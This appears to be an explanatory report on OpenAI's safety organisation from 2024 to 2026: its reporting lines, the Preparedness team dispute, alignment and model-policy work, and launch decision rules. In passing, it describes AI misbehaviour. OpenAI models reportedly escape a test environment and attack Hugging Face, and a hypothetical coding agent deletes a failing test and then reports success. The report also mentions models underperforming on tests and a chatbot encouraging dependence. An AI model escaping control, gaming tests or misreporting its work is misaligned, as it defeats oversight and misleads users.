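| Late 2024 to March 2025 | Johannes Heidecke | Unknown; Altman or Chen | 1 or 2 | Inference from the structure of the company; no statement or report found |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Probably Sam Altman, at least by early 2026 | Probably 1 | Inference from the phrase "direct oversight" in The Information |
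| March to July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Mark Chen | 2 | Altman's message to staff, reported by The Information; Chen's name from commentary by SiliconSnark |
| July 2026 | Saachi Jain (interim) | Mia Glaese | 3 | Chen's memo, seen by WIRED and reported by Zeff; Glaese's line to Chen from commentary and job titles |
| August to December 2026 | Saachi Jain, "head of safety" | Mia Glaese, as far as is known | 3 | OpenAI's statement for Jain's title; the July memo for her manager |

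Every count greater than one assumes that Chen reports to Altman, an inference from Chen's seniority and from Altman's announcement of his promotion in 2025. Brockman's rise makes that inference slightly less certain. In August a source told Axios that Brockman was getting more involved at every level of the company. If he had taken over research as well, Jain would be four steps from Altman. But the accounts of Brockman's wider job mention products, sales and customers, and none of them says that Chen reported to him.

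The number of steps is also only a rough guide to influence. A team leader three steps below the chief executive might speak to him more often than one who reports to him directly. But the count does show how many managers could soften or drop a warning before it reached Altman by the normal route. In early 2026, Heidecke probably reported directly to Altman. By the end of July, there were two people between Altman and Jain, both with jobs in research.

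### Jain from August to December

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Next Web added this statement to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also included it. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reported.

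The statement is unusually good evidence because OpenAI made it on the record and it describes a reporting line. But it covers only the people below Jain. The evidence that she still reported to Glaese in August is the memo from July.

It also shows that Jain's job was broader than Heidecke's had been at first, which did not include Preparedness. By August 2026 the leaders of work on several severe risks reported to Jain. The head of safety was by then responsible for more of the safety work, but was further below the chief executive in the reporting line.

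The spokesperson did not call Jain "interim". Expansión had described her as interim head of Safety Systems as late as 14 August, and The Next Web had written in July that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. OpenAI might have given her the permanent job by the time the spokesperson made the statement. Or the spokesperson may have left out "interim" because it would have weakened the assurance that the work was in good hands. "Head of safety" could even be a separate, broader title that covers both Safety Systems and the work on severe risks.

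OpenAI seems not to have announced a permanent appointment by December 2026. That is only weak evidence that she was still interim, since companies often fill jobs at this level without announcing it. Her status could matter for her independence, because an interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who will decide whether she gets it, probably Glaese and Chen.

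The structure around Jain was still unsettled in August, when Axios cited a WIRED report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. Axios also reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at the company, had left in July, the same month Jain took over.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards stage by stage, from keeping models in closed test environments during research to watching for misuse after launch. It does not set out a new reporting line for the safety staff. Unless OpenAI changed the structure without saying so, Jain ended the year reporting to Glaese, who reported to Chen.

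## What happened to the Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023 with Aleksander Madry as its head. Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from him, the post then seems to have been vacant for about ten months, and Dylan Scandinaro held it for about six months. By August 2026 the team had no head, and the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether these people still form a team.

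### Madry and Candela

Madry came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. He has stayed on leave from his professorship there, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). This made him a little more independent of OpenAI, since he had a job to go back to if he fell out with the company.

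In July 2024 OpenAI moved him from leading the measurement of dangerous capabilities to research on AI reasoning, which aims to make models more capable. Obsolete reported that the company did not announce the change, which came days before a group of US senators wrote to Sam Altman about "emerging safety concerns". The letter can't have caused the move unless OpenAI knew it was coming. Altman's only public explanation seems to be his post of 23 July, which described the handover as part of unifying safety work.

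That post put Preparedness under Weng, who already ran Safety Systems, and Candela. Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the team day to day. After Weng left in November, Candela was the only senior person known to be in charge. His LinkedIn profile later called him "Former Head of Preparedness at OpenAI". He probably answered to Weng while she was there, since she was a vice president responsible for safety, but nobody has reported who managed him after that.

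### A post left empty

In mid-April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. He wrote that he had last contributed code 11 years earlier and wanted to build things again. He had made the switch three weeks before, and until his announcement the public did not know that OpenAI's head of catastrophic risk had left the job. The switch came around 24 March, when OpenAI promoted Mark Chen to chief research officer, but no report connects the two changes.

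An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. The chair was to rotate, with one-year terms. According to the spokesperson, Agarwal was in effect running all the governance work, including the judgements about which safeguards a model needed.

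Agarwal had been leading the SAG for two months when the spokesperson described the arrangement, so she started in about February, some weeks before Candela switched jobs. This suggests that OpenAI did not make the arrangement to cover for him, and his post had probably already lost part of its work when he left it. He had been closely involved in writing the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company published the day after his announcement, so he may have switched jobs because he had finished the work he cared about.

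The SAG dated from 2023, although Obsolete described the second framework as introducing it. The spokesperson explained who would judge the evidence on severe risks, but not who would make sure that the evidence existed. A committee can compare the reports it receives, but it is less able to notice that nobody has tested a model on some new kind of attack and to hire someone to do it, which is normally the job of a full-time head.

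The spokesperson said the rest of the work was spread across several teams that dealt with areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. This divided the work by stage, so for a question about pathogens, one team might study what the model could do, another might run the tests, and another might build the protections. All of them would need to know some biology. The Next Web lists Preparedness evaluations among Johannes Heidecke's work, and he may have taken them over in these months.

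A week before Obsolete's story, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. Whether or not the report was accurate, it was a bad time for Preparedness to lack a head, who would have been the obvious person to request more testing time.

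### The search that led to Scandinaro

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). The advert is some evidence that the arrangement of early 2025 had not worked well enough. If the SAG and the separate teams had covered all the work, OpenAI would have had little reason to pay so much for one person to lead it.

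Public criticism may also have prompted the search for a new head. Mint linked the search to former employees' claims that OpenAI took too few safety measures, and reported that families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides. It also said the new head would work on harms including cybersecurity and mental health. The 2023 framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not mental health as such. So OpenAI may have wanted someone to answer publicly for a wider range of complaints as well as manage tests for catastrophic risks.

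Altman announced on X on 3 February 2026 that he had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, calling him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". Scandinaro confirmed the move in his own post, writing "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). OpenAI had recently disclosed that a new coding model had a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk.

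Scandinaro had spent about nine months at Anthropic, where he was listed on an AI safety team. Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for more than two and a half years and worked on synthetic data for its Gemini models. He had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. Nothing in his career suggests training in virology or hacking. He would have had to rely on specialists for judgements in those fields, which is normal for a manager but matters for what OpenAI did next.

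No account names Scandinaro's manager. If Preparedness was among the safety teams that Chen placed under Mia Glaese in July, Scandinaro reported to her, directly or indirectly, by the end of his time as head.

| Period | Who led Preparedness | Their manager | Main evidence for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | Unknown | OpenAI's announcement of the team |
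| July to November 2024 | Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Unknown for Weng; probably Weng for Candela | Altman's post of 23 July |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Unknown | Candela's LinkedIn profile, reported by Obsolete |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently nobody | None | OpenAI spokesperson's account to Obsolete; the advert of December 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Unknown | Altman's and Scandinaro's posts on X |
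| From August 2026 | Separate leaders for three subject areas | Saachi Jain | OpenAI's statement to ETV Bharat and other outlets |

### The dispute of August 2026

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI described this as streamlining before its initial public offering. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which is based on the Financial Times report, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

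The timing made the team's breakup look bad. Earlier in July, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that outside experts were concerned OpenAI might have crossed limits it had set for itself. About a week later, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up the team responsible for assessing such limits.

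On 18 August a spokesperson told several outlets, in identical words, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to the three research leaders under Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) leads with the denial and includes an update apologising for inaccurate information. The Next Web kept its original article under a note about the denial, and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The outlets' updates all rely on the same statement, so they count as one piece of evidence.

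Both accounts say that OpenAI divided the work by subject. The Financial Times wrote that senior staff were responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the spokesperson listed research leaders for those areas. The accounts also seem to agree that Scandinaro no longer leads the team. The spokesperson did not mention him, but Engadget wrote that it "understands" he has left the post. Journalists often use that word for information a company gave them but did not want to be quoted on.

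The main dispute is whether a team still exists, which depends partly on what counts as a team. If the biology and cybersecurity specialists still meet, share a budget and plan their tests together, the Financial Times was wrong to call the team disbanded. If each group now works inside a larger team and they share only a manager, Jain, "Preparedness" is mostly a label for their work. The spokesperson's statement fits either case, since it named a common manager but gave no staff count, budget or team head.

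Engadget and the Financial Times also differ, less obviously, on when OpenAI divided the work. Engadget reported that Scandinaro's departure from the post was "the only change to the team". If so, the subject leaders must already have been in place under him, and OpenAI only removed the manager between them and Jain. The Financial Times described a bigger change, in which senior staff in other teams took over responsibilities that had belonged to Preparedness.

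It is unclear how much of a team Scandinaro had. In April 2025 OpenAI said that the work was spread over several teams. But in 2026 the director Zico Kolter listed Preparedness among the groups that made up the company's safety staff, which suggests that OpenAI had rebuilt the team or never fully dissolved it. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have lost a job in July, although Engadget's original article referred to staff cuts.

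OpenAI most likely abolished or suspended the post of head, kept the specialists, and had their leaders report to Jain. One side could then say the team had ended and the other could deny it, both more or less honestly. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the milder description, because a share sale was ahead and the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. But a flat, on-the-record denial would be risky if former members of the team could easily prove it false, so a group of some kind probably remains.

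Scandinaro did not leave the company. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he would focus on the implications of recursively self-improving AI. This overlaps with self-improvement, one of the three subject areas, so he might be the research leader for that area who reports to Jain, or he might equally be doing research without managing a team. No successor as head of Preparedness has been reported.

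### What a division by subject gains and loses

The case for dividing the work by subject is fairly strong. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, a tester has to know which laboratory steps usually fail and whether the model's advice would fix them. Judging a cyber capability requires knowing how hard a particular system is to break into. Few people know both, and a general manager such as Scandinaro would mostly have had to pass on what the specialists told him. If the leader for biology can take a finding directly to Jain, one fewer person can misunderstand it.

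The protections differ as well. A model can refuse detailed questions about making pathogens with fairly little disruption, since few customers need the answers. Refusing questions about software flaws causes more disruption, because people who defend computer systems ask the same things as attackers. Self-improvement might be most dangerous inside OpenAI, before any customer has the model. A single set of rules would suit these cases badly. Separate leaders also make the company less vulnerable to another vacancy, because if one leaves, the other two areas still have somebody in charge.

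The weakness is that risks can combine. OpenAI could realistically test a model that comes close to both its most serious cybersecurity threshold and its AI self-improvement threshold. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI systems could already carry out research and cybersecurity tasks and might increasingly "drive their own development" (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

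The cyber testers find that the model can break into well-protected systems but needs a person's help with one step, so they place it just under the threshold. The self-improvement testers find that it can train a small model for a narrow task but can't plan a long research project, and they also place it just under. Both results could be correct, but if the model can train a small model to do the difficult step, it no longer needs the person. Neither group would find this out, because the cyber testers didn't give the model the computing power to train anything, and the self-improvement testers had no reason to ask it to break into anything.

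Combining the two results also changes the chance of a mistake. If each leader thinks their own score has a 10% chance of being too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one score is too low is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the errors instead share a cause, such as a model that performs worse in tests than it can, that chance could be as low as 10%, but both scores would then be too low together. A leader who sees only one score can't tell whether the errors are independent or share a cause.

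The safeguards could conflict too. The leader for cybersecurity might want to give the model to a few trusted security companies so they can fix flaws before criminals find them. The leader for self-improvement might be relying on OpenAI to keep the model on its own closely watched machines. Each plan makes sense for its own risk, but giving the model to other companies would undo the second plan.

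The Next Web wrote that after the change "no single team now holds the whole picture". Jain can still see it, since all the subject leaders report to her, and the SAG can compare their findings when it reviews a launch. But Jain also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and the SAG would compare tests only after they are finished, when it may be too late to design one that covers both fields. A head of Preparedness could have asked for that test months earlier, and would have had no other teams competing for attention.

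This loss is easy to overrate. OpenAI had no head of Preparedness for most of 2025, so it had already gone without a single view of the risks for longer than Scandinaro provided one. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved both hacking skill and a loss of control, happened while he was in the post. Having a head makes it more likely that somebody looks for combined risks, but does not ensure that they find them. OpenAI could also recover much of what it lost by having one experienced evaluator under Jain design tests across subjects. No report shows whether it has done so.

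Madry might now supply some of the overall view. He left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the economy, and in October he announced that he was coming back because safety had to become a central priority. According to Infobae, Pachocki had asked Madry to work with him on the pace and consequences of AI progress and how these should affect OpenAI's strategy. Altman wrote that the company had asked Madry to take charge of this. The job seems to be more about how fast OpenAI should move than about scoring particular models, and none of the three men said that the subject leaders would report to Madry.

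## Where did alignment research and model policy go?

After Superalignment closed, alignment research went to research leaders, while model policy appears to have stayed in Safety Systems. The post-training team seems to have taken over only one group that worked partly on safety. But alignment methods and model policies mostly take effect during post-training, so that team's leaders strongly influenced the work of safety staff in other teams.

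### Alignment research after Schulman

OpenAI made John Schulman its head of alignment science in May 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic*, he also co-led post-training. NBC DFW wrote that he "had been" a co-leader, so he may have given up that job when he took on alignment. If he held both jobs, he could have put a successful alignment method straight into the next model. He would also have failed the appointment test, because while leading alignment he would have been responsible for getting models ready for release.

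Schulman stayed in the alignment post for less than three months. On 5 August he told colleagues that he was leaving for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, according to the copy of his note in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* (Sodium, 2024).

Schulman's account is better evidence than an ordinary polite farewell, because he raised the subject himself and what he said conflicted with Leike's complaint in May. But he also wrote that at Anthropic he could work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in", which suggests that such people were becoming harder to find at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he left Anthropic after about six months for Mira Murati's start-up.

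OpenAI does not appear to have announced who led alignment research after Schulman left. The first firmly dated account of a successor seems to be from July 2026, 23 months later, when WIRED called Mia Glaese the head of alignment. It is unclear how long she had held the post, and she may have taken over directly from Schulman. Johannes Heidecke may also have led some of the work, since The Next Web lists model alignment among his responsibilities. Or alignment research may have had no single leader for a time, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it was integrating the Superalignment group across its research.

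Two undated profiles, neither a strong source, describe Glaese's wider job. Summify, a website with short entries on people mentioned in videos, lists her as a vice president of research whose teams worked on alignment, human data (examples and judgements people supply for training) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Antoine Buteau's profile lists alignment, human data and capability evaluations, but not Codex. If Summify is right about Codex, the head of alignment was once again also responsible for making a product more capable. She probably already reported to Mark Chen in this job, though no published memo or statement confirms it.

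Some press accounts confuse her team with Joshua Achiam's mission alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026. Platformer reported that Achiam's team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls Achiam the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team" and quotes an advert for researchers who would develop ways to make AI "robustly follow human intent", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had closed its alignment research. Glaese was still head of alignment months after Achiam's team closed.

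It is also unclear whether Glaese kept running alignment research day to day after she took on the safety teams in July 2026 or passed the job to someone else. Axios noted that OpenAI was still reorganizing its alignment teams in August, so an arrangement made in July may not have lasted through the summer.

### How alignment research differs from safety testing

OpenAI director Zico Kolter said that the alignment team helps train models to "align with human values", while Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*).

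Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, then tells the user that everything works. An alignment researcher would try to find out what in training had rewarded this, and might train several small models with different rewards to see which stopped doing it. The researcher could spend a year on the problem and learn little. An evaluator in Safety Systems would give the finished model several hundred coding tasks, count how often it cheated, and have to report the figure before launch.

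Safety research and model training overlap at OpenAI. An undated advert for a technical lead in safety research asks for someone who will evaluate the company's models for risks and also put new methods into its core model training. The person would work with "related alignment teams" and "the rest of the research organization". The words "the rest of" suggest that OpenAI already counted some safety researchers as part of research when it wrote the advert.

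Safety testers also check whether alignment training has worked. OpenAI's alignment methods, for example, had not removed the misaligned behaviour it reported in GPT-5.6. Glaese became the testers' senior manager in the week GPT-5.6 launched. She could now get alignment researchers to work on a bad result more quickly, but it might also reflect poorly on her own alignment work.

### Vallone's model policy team

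Andrea Vallone founded the model policy team and spent three years at OpenAI, where she contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and its reasoning models, according to The Decoder. Kolter said the team develops the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

In 2025 much of Vallone's work concerned people who came to ChatGPT in distress or grew dependent on it. She described this as a question with "almost no established precedents". Her team led an October report for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was very roughly one user in 800. Hundreds of thousands of users might show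 signs of a manic or psychotic crisis, and some may be in both groups.

Vallone told colleagues in October that she would leave at the end of the year. OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told WIRED that the company was looking for a replacement and that the team would report directly to Heidecke in the meantime. When a manager leaves, the staff often report to that manager's boss for a while, so Vallone most likely worked under Heidecke already and the team probably didn't move to another part of the company.

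Vallone did not give a public reason for leaving. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, listed her among several people who left as OpenAI put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research. Two unnamed people familiar with her exit said she had an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. Vallone did not comment, but the sources' account is plausible because OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be pleasant enough to attract more users, and users become attached more easily to a pleasant chatbot.

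In January 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) reported that Vallone had joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she would work under Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment. OpenAI had separate teams for alignment and model policy, but her move shows that another company could place a policy specialist within alignment.

OpenAI does not appear to have named Vallone's successor. Her former team most likely stayed in Safety Systems after July 2026, where it would report to Saachi Jain and, through her, to Glaese. Kolter listed model policy separately from Safety Systems, so the team might instead report directly to Glaese.

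### From a written rule to a trained reply

A policy document changes a model's behaviour only after staff turn it into training examples, rules for grading replies, and a reward, which is the score the model learns to increase. The following example is invented but uses common post-training methods.

Suppose a user writes, "You're the only one I can talk to." The policy staff decide that the model should answer warmly, not present itself as a substitute for other people, and encourage the user to contact someone they trust. If the user also mentions a plan for suicide, the model should urge them to get immediate help. The staff also have to describe exceptions, such as when a user is joking or writing dialogue for a play.

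They then write several hundred conversations with good replies, and the post-training team trains the model to imitate those replies. This teaches the model roughly what a good reply looks like, but many of the conversations it will have with users won't be covered by the examples.

For some rules, staff write questions that a person or another model can answer about any reply, such as whether it acknowledges what the user said, suggests contacting another person, or claims that the chatbot is all the company the user needs. The answers produce a policy score between 0 and 1. The rule-based rewards that Heidecke worked on use this method.

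The model also gets a score for how much users are likely to enjoy a reply, and the post-training team has to combine the two. One simple method is to multiply the policy score by a weight, *w*, and add it to the enjoyment score. Imagine that the model produces two replies:

| Reply | Enjoyment score | Policy score | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll always be here. You don't need anyone else." | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
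| "I'm glad you told me. Could you call your sister tonight?" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 1.15 |

Training pushes the model towards the first reply, which breaks the rule, when the weight is 0.2, and towards the second when it is 0.5. The change happens at about 0.29, where the two totals are equal. Even if the policy staff wrote an excellent rule and graded both replies correctly, the model would still learn to break the rule if someone else set the weight too low.

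The head of post-training has other ways to affect the result. If the policy staff finish their rule a week after a training run begins, the head can add it to that run or leave it for the next one. The head also decides how many of the examples to use, and whether to check if later training on coding or mathematics has weakened the behaviour. But a rule does not have to wait for the next major model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made its distress changes in a later update to that model.

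Evaluators then test the model on conversations that were not in its training data. If it gave bad replies in 100 of 1,000 such conversations before the update and in 30 afterwards, that would be a 70% reduction, within the 65% to 80% that OpenAI reported for its own changes. But a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If a million people had these conversations in a week and 10% got a bad reply before the update, a 70% reduction would still leave 30,000 people getting one.

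The evaluators should also test for too much caution, such as giving a helpline number to someone who is only annoyed about a bad day at work. Users had complained that GPT-5 was surprisingly cold when it came out, so a test that only looked for too little caution could have made that problem worse. Ideally, someone other than the people who wrote the grading questions would write at least part of the test. If the same people wrote both and forgot that some users hint at suicide without using the word, both the training and the test would miss those users.

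Safety Systems can apply some policies without post-training. For example, it could run a separate program that looks for signs of suicide planning and shows the user a helpline number. This is often faster than retraining the model, but it's a poor way to make thousands of ordinary replies a little less possessive.

### Who has led post-training

According to McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs*, William Fedus, who had helped develop the company's reasoning models, took over post-training when Barret Zoph left in September 2024. Business Insider India called the team an "essential chokepoint" that products had to pass through before public release. Fedus later left to work on AI for physics, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's post-training chief William Fedus departs to launch science startup*.

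By August 2025 Max Schwarzer led OpenAI's post-training team. That month OpenAI placed under him the remaining staff of Model Behavior, a group that worked partly on replies to distressed users. He headed post-training for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, according to The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic*. The update to how GPT-5 responds to distress therefore probably went through his team, although Vallone's team led the policy work.

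Schwarzer announced in March 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on reinforcement learning, or training models with rewards (exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026)). It is unclear who has headed post-training since then. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* introduces Dubois as co-leader of the Post-training Frontiers team, but that could be one of several post-training teams.

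OpenAI therefore lost three heads of post-training in about 18 months, while Safety Systems changed heads once. Even if every new head of post-training cared about safety, the turnover could have been a nuisance for policy staff, who would have had to explain again why a particular rule needed more examples or a higher weight.

The table shows where each function went. It leaves out Preparedness, which had its own leaders for most of this time.

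| Function | Leader | Part of OpenAI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, May to August 2024 | John Schulman | Research, with a link to post-training through Schulman | OpenAI's statement for his alignment role; press accounts for post-training |
| Alignment research, by July 2026 | Mia Glaese | Research | Chen's memo, seen by WIRED |
| Model policy, until the end of 2025 | Andrea Vallone | Probably Safety Systems | Inference from OpenAI's statement about her departure |
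| Model policy, from the end of 2025 | Johannes Heidecke in the interim, then probably Saachi Jain | Safety Systems | OpenAI's statement for Heidecke; inference for Jain |
| Model Behavior, from August 2025 | Max Schwarzer, until March 2026 | Post-training | Report by WIRED |
| Safety evaluations and safeguards, from late 2024 | Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Safety Systems | Kolter's description of the work; Chen's memo for Jain |

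The reporting lines would affect who settled a disagreement about a rule between policy staff and the head of post-training. Schwarzer was a vice president of research, so he probably reported to Chen. The nearest manager he shared with Heidecke was therefore probably Altman until March 2026, and Chen after that. Since July, Glaese has probably been able to argue for a policy as an equal of whoever heads post-training, but Chen would still make the decision.

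Many disagreements would be too small to take to Chen. If post-training staff had room for only 200 of the 2,000 examples the policy team wanted, they might treat the cut as ordinary scheduling. The policy team might not find out that the cut mattered until the evaluators tested the model.

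## Who can stop a training run or a launch?

Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to launch a model. The safety staff advise him, but Saachi Jain, the head of safety, cannot formally stop a launch. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release. The rules on training runs are less extensive, and the strictest apply only once a model is already very dangerous.

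The effect of an objection depends on whether the person making it can advise, approve or veto. Managers can ignore advice. If a launch needs someone's approval, it can't go ahead until that person agrees, so an unanswered question delays it. Someone with a veto can stop the launch, but it goes ahead if they are busy or nobody tells them about a problem.

### The Preparedness Framework's decision rules

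Under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, evaluators put their test results into a Capabilities Report before a launch. If the model may be dangerous, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the reports and can recommend the launch or ask for more tests. If it finds the safeguards too weak, it can propose better ones or a more limited release.

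The SAG itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI always counts a new frontier model as covered, but a modest-looking update to an old one may not be. If the SAG rules that the update is covered, evaluators have to test it before launch, which might delay the launch by a week even if no one calls for a delay.

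OpenAI describes the SAG as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, but the company's leadership appoints the members and the chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. OpenAI does not appear to have named the current members, or a successor to Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025 and had left the company by August 2026. The short terms make it easy to remove a difficult member, since leadership could decline to reappoint someone who argued for too many delays, without having to fire them.

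Altman or his designee also decides whether to accept any risk that remains after the safeguards, and how much staff and funding the safeguards get. The SAG still can't delay a launch by prolonging its review. OpenAI wrote that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The framework doesn't restrict whom Altman may designate. He could choose Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who would then approve models that his own organisation had built. Chen would base those decisions on evidence from safety staff who report to him through Mia Glaese. Altman could also choose Jain, who would then approve launches instead of advising on them, and OpenAI wouldn't need to change the framework. No public account shows that Altman has designated either of them.

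The board can reverse the leadership's decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports. Under the 2023 Preparedness Framework, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sent each case to the board, but the 2025 version dropped that step. The directors therefore depend more on what managers choose to show them, or on knowing what to ask for. The 2025 version also gave employees the right to request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An employee could use this to find out whether Altman had launched a model against the group's advice.

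For most models, these rules cover the launch and the security of the model's files, but not whether training should continue. If a model reaches the Critical level, at which it could cause severe harm in a new way, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by finishing a document. It must also have safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The SAG would assess whether they do, and Altman or his designee would decide.

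OpenAI can also lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. If the SAG found a model's safeguards inadequate, Altman could therefore decide to lower the requirement under these conditions, though having to announce the change would constrain him.

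### The revision that OpenAI promised

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, when it published a second document to meet Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on a launch. It also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, oversight of severe risks there. The directors of a subsidiary seem unlikely to overrule the parent company on a launch.

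In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as launches, but gave no date. The revision does not seem to have appeared by early November. The safety posts that OpenAI published between 7 October and 9 November include a new version of the Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI might have released one in September, but it would probably have drawn more notice because Astra launched that month.

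The 2025 rules most likely still applied on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had written only that it expected to update the rules before a model reached that level, so it didn't break a promise. But it had to handle its first Critical model under rules it had never meant to use for one.

### The board committee

At first the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI named Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman to lead it, so Altman was helping to write advice about his own decisions. The retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June 2024, and Altman left in September. The committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025)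 said that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI accepted conditions to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to object.

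The most detailed conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. So if a director thinks a model is dangerous in a way the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover, such as by worsening users' mental health, the committee can still stop the release. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to this authority.

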